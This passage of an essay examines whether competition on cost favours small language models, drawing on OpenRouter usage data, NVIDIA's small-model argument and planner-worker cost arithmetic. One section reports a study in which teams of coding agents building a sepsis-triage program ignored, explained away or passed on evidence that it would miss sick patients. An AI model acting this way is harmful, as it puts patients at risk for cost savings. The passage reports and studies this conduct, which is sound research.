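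Self-checking is especially vulnerable to this mistake, because most checks find nothing. Suppose a check takes 500 tokens, corrects a wrong answer in 3% of cases and spoils a right one in 1%. Accuracy rises by 2 percentage points, so each additional right answer takes 25,000 tokens, which cost 2.5 cents. The check is well worth it for anyone who loses a dollar from an error, but a penalty of 0.005 per token would deduct 2.5 from the reward for an average gain of 0.02.

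Competition would most readily remove deliberation where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, or where wrong answers earn as much as right ones. The first condition held in the experiment where reasoning shrank to ten tokens, and the second in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market. Reasoning meant to inform a reader is even more vulnerable, because tests that check only the answer don't reward it. It would last only if buyers or regulators checked the explanation as well as the result.

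## What buyers and developers choose in practice

If competition on computing cost already favours small minds, small language models should be doing a growing share of paid work. Few published figures measure this share directly, because companies that keep a model's weights private rarely disclose how many parameters it has. It is easier to find figures on price and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Open-weight models tend to be cheap because many companies can serve the same model and undercut each other, but a cheap or open model is not necessarily small.

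### Who gets the tokens and who gets the money

The largest public record comes from OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the share of its tokens processed by open-weight models rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. The average price per token fell by 84% between early January and late November. Closed models still received nearly three quarters of customers' spending, so their tokens cost roughly ten times as much on average as those of open-weight models. Kitson reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) that open-weight models first processed a majority of tokens on a second platform, Vercel's AI Gateway, in August.

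Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, found that about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models priced below $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% to models priced at $5 or more. The expensive models can still bring in as much money. If the cheap ones average 20 cents per million tokens, then of every 100 million tokens, the 80 million from cheap models would bring in $16, and the 3.3 million from models priced at $5 would bring in $16.50.

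Several developers call a faster, cheaper version of a model "Flash". In the week to 7 December, five of the ten most used models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* were Flash models, and they processed 79% of the top ten's tokens. Customers of the Chinese developer Z.ai used the Flash version of GLM 5.3 3.4 times as much as the full version. Anthropic's customers preferred the larger model, and on the latest day in the rankings their use of Opus 5.5 was 3.3 times their use of Haiku 5.5.

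Agents' tokens made up 79% of OpenRouter's total in November and cost 12 cents per million, compared with 41 cents for people's tokens. This doesn't show that agents use smaller models, because agents also use a different mix of tokens. At each step, an agent usually sends the model all its earlier instructions, files and results again, which raises its token count, and input made up 99% of agents' tokens in October. Much of that input is already in the model's cache. On average, an uncached input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached input token. Suppose 90% of an agent's tokens are cached input, 9% new input and 1% output, while a person's are 80% new input and 20% output. The person then pays about six times as much per token for the same model.

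The little evidence on size itself points instead toward larger models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found that small models were losing their share of open-weight use on OpenRouter to medium and large ones, based on traffic up to November 2025. Two models that were new to the rankings in December 2026 allow a rough comparison. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token, while Alibaba's Qwen4 35B has 35 billion and uses 3 billion. Ergo processed five times as many tokens, which took about 90 times as much arithmetic. However, OpenRouter does not count use on people's own computers, where many Qwen users can run the model because it fills only about 18 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight.

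OpenRouter's figures also exclude customers who buy directly from a developer, and those customers may divide their spending between large and small models quite differently.

### The sizes that developers sell

Developers sell models in several sizes, though competition would leave only one if it were best for every job. Anthropic's current model names include Haiku, Opus and Fable, and OpenAI's include Luna, Sol and Astra. Alibaba has released a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and previewed another with 2.4 trillion, almost 70 times as many. The catalogue Inferse (2026) lists 107 models from OpenAI, 52 from the Qwen family, 43 from Google and 33 from Anthropic, but these counts include old versions, so buyers have fewer current models to choose from.

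Developers of open-weight models describe some of their compression. In 2025 DeepSeek published small reasoning models that it had trained on the outputs of its large model R1. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models that year with most of the weights already quantized to about 4 bits, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K2 Thinking. Buyers of models released this way get the quantized version by default.

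Some developers also distil their competitors' models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that, according to federal investigators, major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American frontier models and replicate their abilities. If so, the prices of these developers' models do not reflect the full cost of creating their abilities, because American companies paid part of that cost.

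Makers of closed models disclose much less about how they produce their cheaper versions. A company could quantize a model it serves and keep selling it under the same name. Buyers would then be using a cheaper model without knowing it, and usage figures would not show the change. Von Rad and colleagues' results suggest that such a model might keep its knowledge but become less safe.

### Chinese models in American companies

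In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees published a report on their investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They concluded that both start-ups and large corporations choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

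Some of this use is large-scale routine work. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on US servers. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so their use does not appear in any developer's sales.

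The chairs want Congress to support American open-weight models and to bar Chinese ones from federal contract work, so they have a reason to stress how far adoption has gone. But the companies' own accounts fit the cost argument well. The companies use cheap models for short, repetitive tasks where an error usually does limited damage. They also value being able to retrain a model on their own data, which they could not do with most closed models at any price.

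These buyers give up only a few months of progress. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index of test scores and counted the days since a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Epoch AI, a research institute that uses a different index, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. Kimi and Ergo are large models, so these figures show how soon an ability becomes available without the original developer's markup, but are much weaker evidence of how soon small models acquire it.

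Many buyers pay for closed models rather than wait for open ones to catch up. According to Interconnects AI, a newsletter about language models, the cost of a task drops steeply once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. The reason to pay is clearest for long tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models learn to handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours about four months after closed ones, and that either kind will do for shorter tasks. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a small difference in reliability per step matters most when a task has many steps.

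### NVIDIA's case for small models

The best-known argument that small models should do most of this work comes from researchers at the chip company NVIDIA. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers one user fast enough to be practical. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The paper estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

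Their main argument is that agents use only a small part of what a language model can do. An agent's program repeatedly calls the model for the same few tasks, such as extracting a date or filling in a template, and needs every answer in the same format. A general model's ability to write poetry or use five other formats is wasted, and the other formats are an extra source of errors. A developer can replace the large model by logging its calls, sorting them into recurring types, and training a small model for each type on some 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

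Belcak and colleagues also looked at three open-source agents and judged that small models could reliably handle about 40%, 60% and 70% of the agents' model calls. They did not test this by replacing the calls. The saving depends on how much of the bill the replaced calls account for. If every call costs the same, replacing 60% of them with a model 20 times cheaper cuts the bill by 57%. If those calls are short and make up only 30% of the bill, the saving is about 29%.

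NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells graphics cards that people use to run small models at home, and the paper recommends several of NVIDIA's models and programs. But the company also sells chips to the data centres that run the largest models, so it stands to gain whether buyers choose small models or large ones.

Critics reply that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even on narrow tasks. Belcak and colleagues answer that developers can train the small model for its one task, let it reason for longer, and break hard problems into simple pieces. The last method works only if something else can break up the problem correctly.

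Belcak and colleagues find it harder to dismiss a second objection, that a specialist model may sit idle for much of the day while a general model serves many customers at once. In the earlier example of a model with 8 billion parameters, a token cost 13 times as much with one user as with 64, which would cancel most of a 10- to 30-fold saving. They concede that this question remains open. They also accept that the industry may stay with large models simply because it has already invested so much in serving them.

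Events since then have partly supported them. Agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens has grown from 19% to 79% in a year, mostly on cheap models. But these are general-purpose models that data centres serve to many customers, and hardly anyone on the platform seems to use a separate specialist model for each type of call.

### Large planners and small workers

Belcak and colleagues recommend combining large and small models for jobs that need general reasoning. A large model receives the request, breaks it into steps, and writes instructions for each. Small models carry out the steps and return their results in a fixed format. An ordinary program checks what it can, and the large model combines the results or revises the plan. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) instead makes small models the default and uses a large one for the hardest cases, which is close to a cascade.

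Suppose a job takes 1 million tokens, and a large model costs $5 per million tokens while a small one costs 25 cents. Using only the large model costs $5. If the large model uses 100,000 tokens for planning and small models handle the other 900,000, the total is about 73 cents. But if the large model also reads 300,000 tokens of the small models' results, the total rises to about $2.23, of which $1.50 is for reading. The owner can save money by making the small models' reports shorter, but the large model might then miss something.

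Each handover also loses the benefit of the cache, because a model cannot use intermediate results that another model computed. When a small worker takes over a long conversation, it must process the whole conversation as new input. If new input costs eight times as much as cached input, a worker priced at an eighth of the planner's rates saves nothing on its first reading. A worker is therefore cheapest when it needs little background.

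### What dividing the work can cost

Dividing a job can also change how the agents behave. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming job to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, so the experiment tests the effect of dividing the work separately from the effect of model size.

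In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach the first goal. Treating only those 27 and discharging everyone else would bring the average cost to $1,445.

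The teams tended to save money at the expense of patients. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's programs had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A buyer therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from the capability of its model or from the team's behaviour on another task.

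Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Coders responsible for one module rarely ran the whole program on real data. When they noticed that it would miss sick patients, they more often ignored this, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 4 points. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

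Letting the agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the total gain to 32 points. This supports the explanation better than the statistical adjustment does, because the researchers directly changed who was responsible for safety and the share of cases caught then rose.

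A system can thus lose a disposition that every model in it still has. In Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, minds lose functions by handing them over, but here no model had been assigned the function in the first place. The remedy also takes computing, because a model has to review the whole job. Owners who cut costs by giving each worker less to read may remove that review. It is unknown whether small workers would make the problem worse, because Srinivasan and colleagues did not test teams of mixed sizes.

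### Other reasons for choosing a model

Prices can differ from running costs. The House committees reported that leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses with the help of state investment funds and subsidized computing. The ninth most used model in OpenRouter's rankings was a free version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large model with 550 billion parameters. Because its users pay nothing, its popularity is weak evidence of how much computing it takes. If the subsidies end, some models that are cheap today may become expensive to use.

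Buyers may also stay with a model they no longer prefer if replacing it would take too long. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. A well-known brand can also keep customers, because a manager who picks a familiar supplier is less likely to be blamed for a failure. Regulation can rule out a model regardless of its cost, as the proposed ban on Chinese models in federal contracts would.

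Some users need a small model because of their hardware, even when money is no obstacle. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone. They have no signal, so they could not use a larger model in a data centre, however little it cost. Companies that already own large clusters of chips have less reason to choose a small model, since running a big one on idle hardware costs them little extra.

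People also value qualities in models that are unrelated to cost per task. Aubakirova and colleagues found that creative role-play was among the most popular uses on OpenRouter. Role-play users may pay more for a character with a convincing personality. If they do, competition would preserve the expressive abilities that Ning and colleagues saw weaken in pruned models.

### Telling selection on cost from selection on quality

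When a buyer switches from an old model to a new one that is both cheaper and better, the switch does not show which improvement mattered. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports a price elasticity of 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.2 in the fourth, meaning that token use rose by roughly 5.5% and then 1.2% for each 1% fall in price. These figures do not isolate the effect of price on buyers' choices, because the average price also falls when customers move to cheaper models.

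A price cut on an unchanged model would give better evidence, because a rise in its share of a fixed set of tasks would show that buyers respond to cost. An improved version at the same price would test their response to quality. DeepSeek's rankings may contain a case of this second kind. Over thirty days, use of V4.1 Flash fell by 37% while use of a newer version, labelled 1017, rose by 141%. If both versions cost the same per task, most of that change reflects quality or buyers' interest in trying something new.

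A platform could go further and run an experiment in which it randomly assigns similar tasks to different models, records what each accepted result cost, including retries and checking, and then varies the prices customers see. To show whether models are getting smaller, it would also have to publish how many parameters each model uses per token and how many bits it uses per weight. Researchers could then convert tokens into computing and distinguish a rise in small models' share of requests from a rise in their share of computing.
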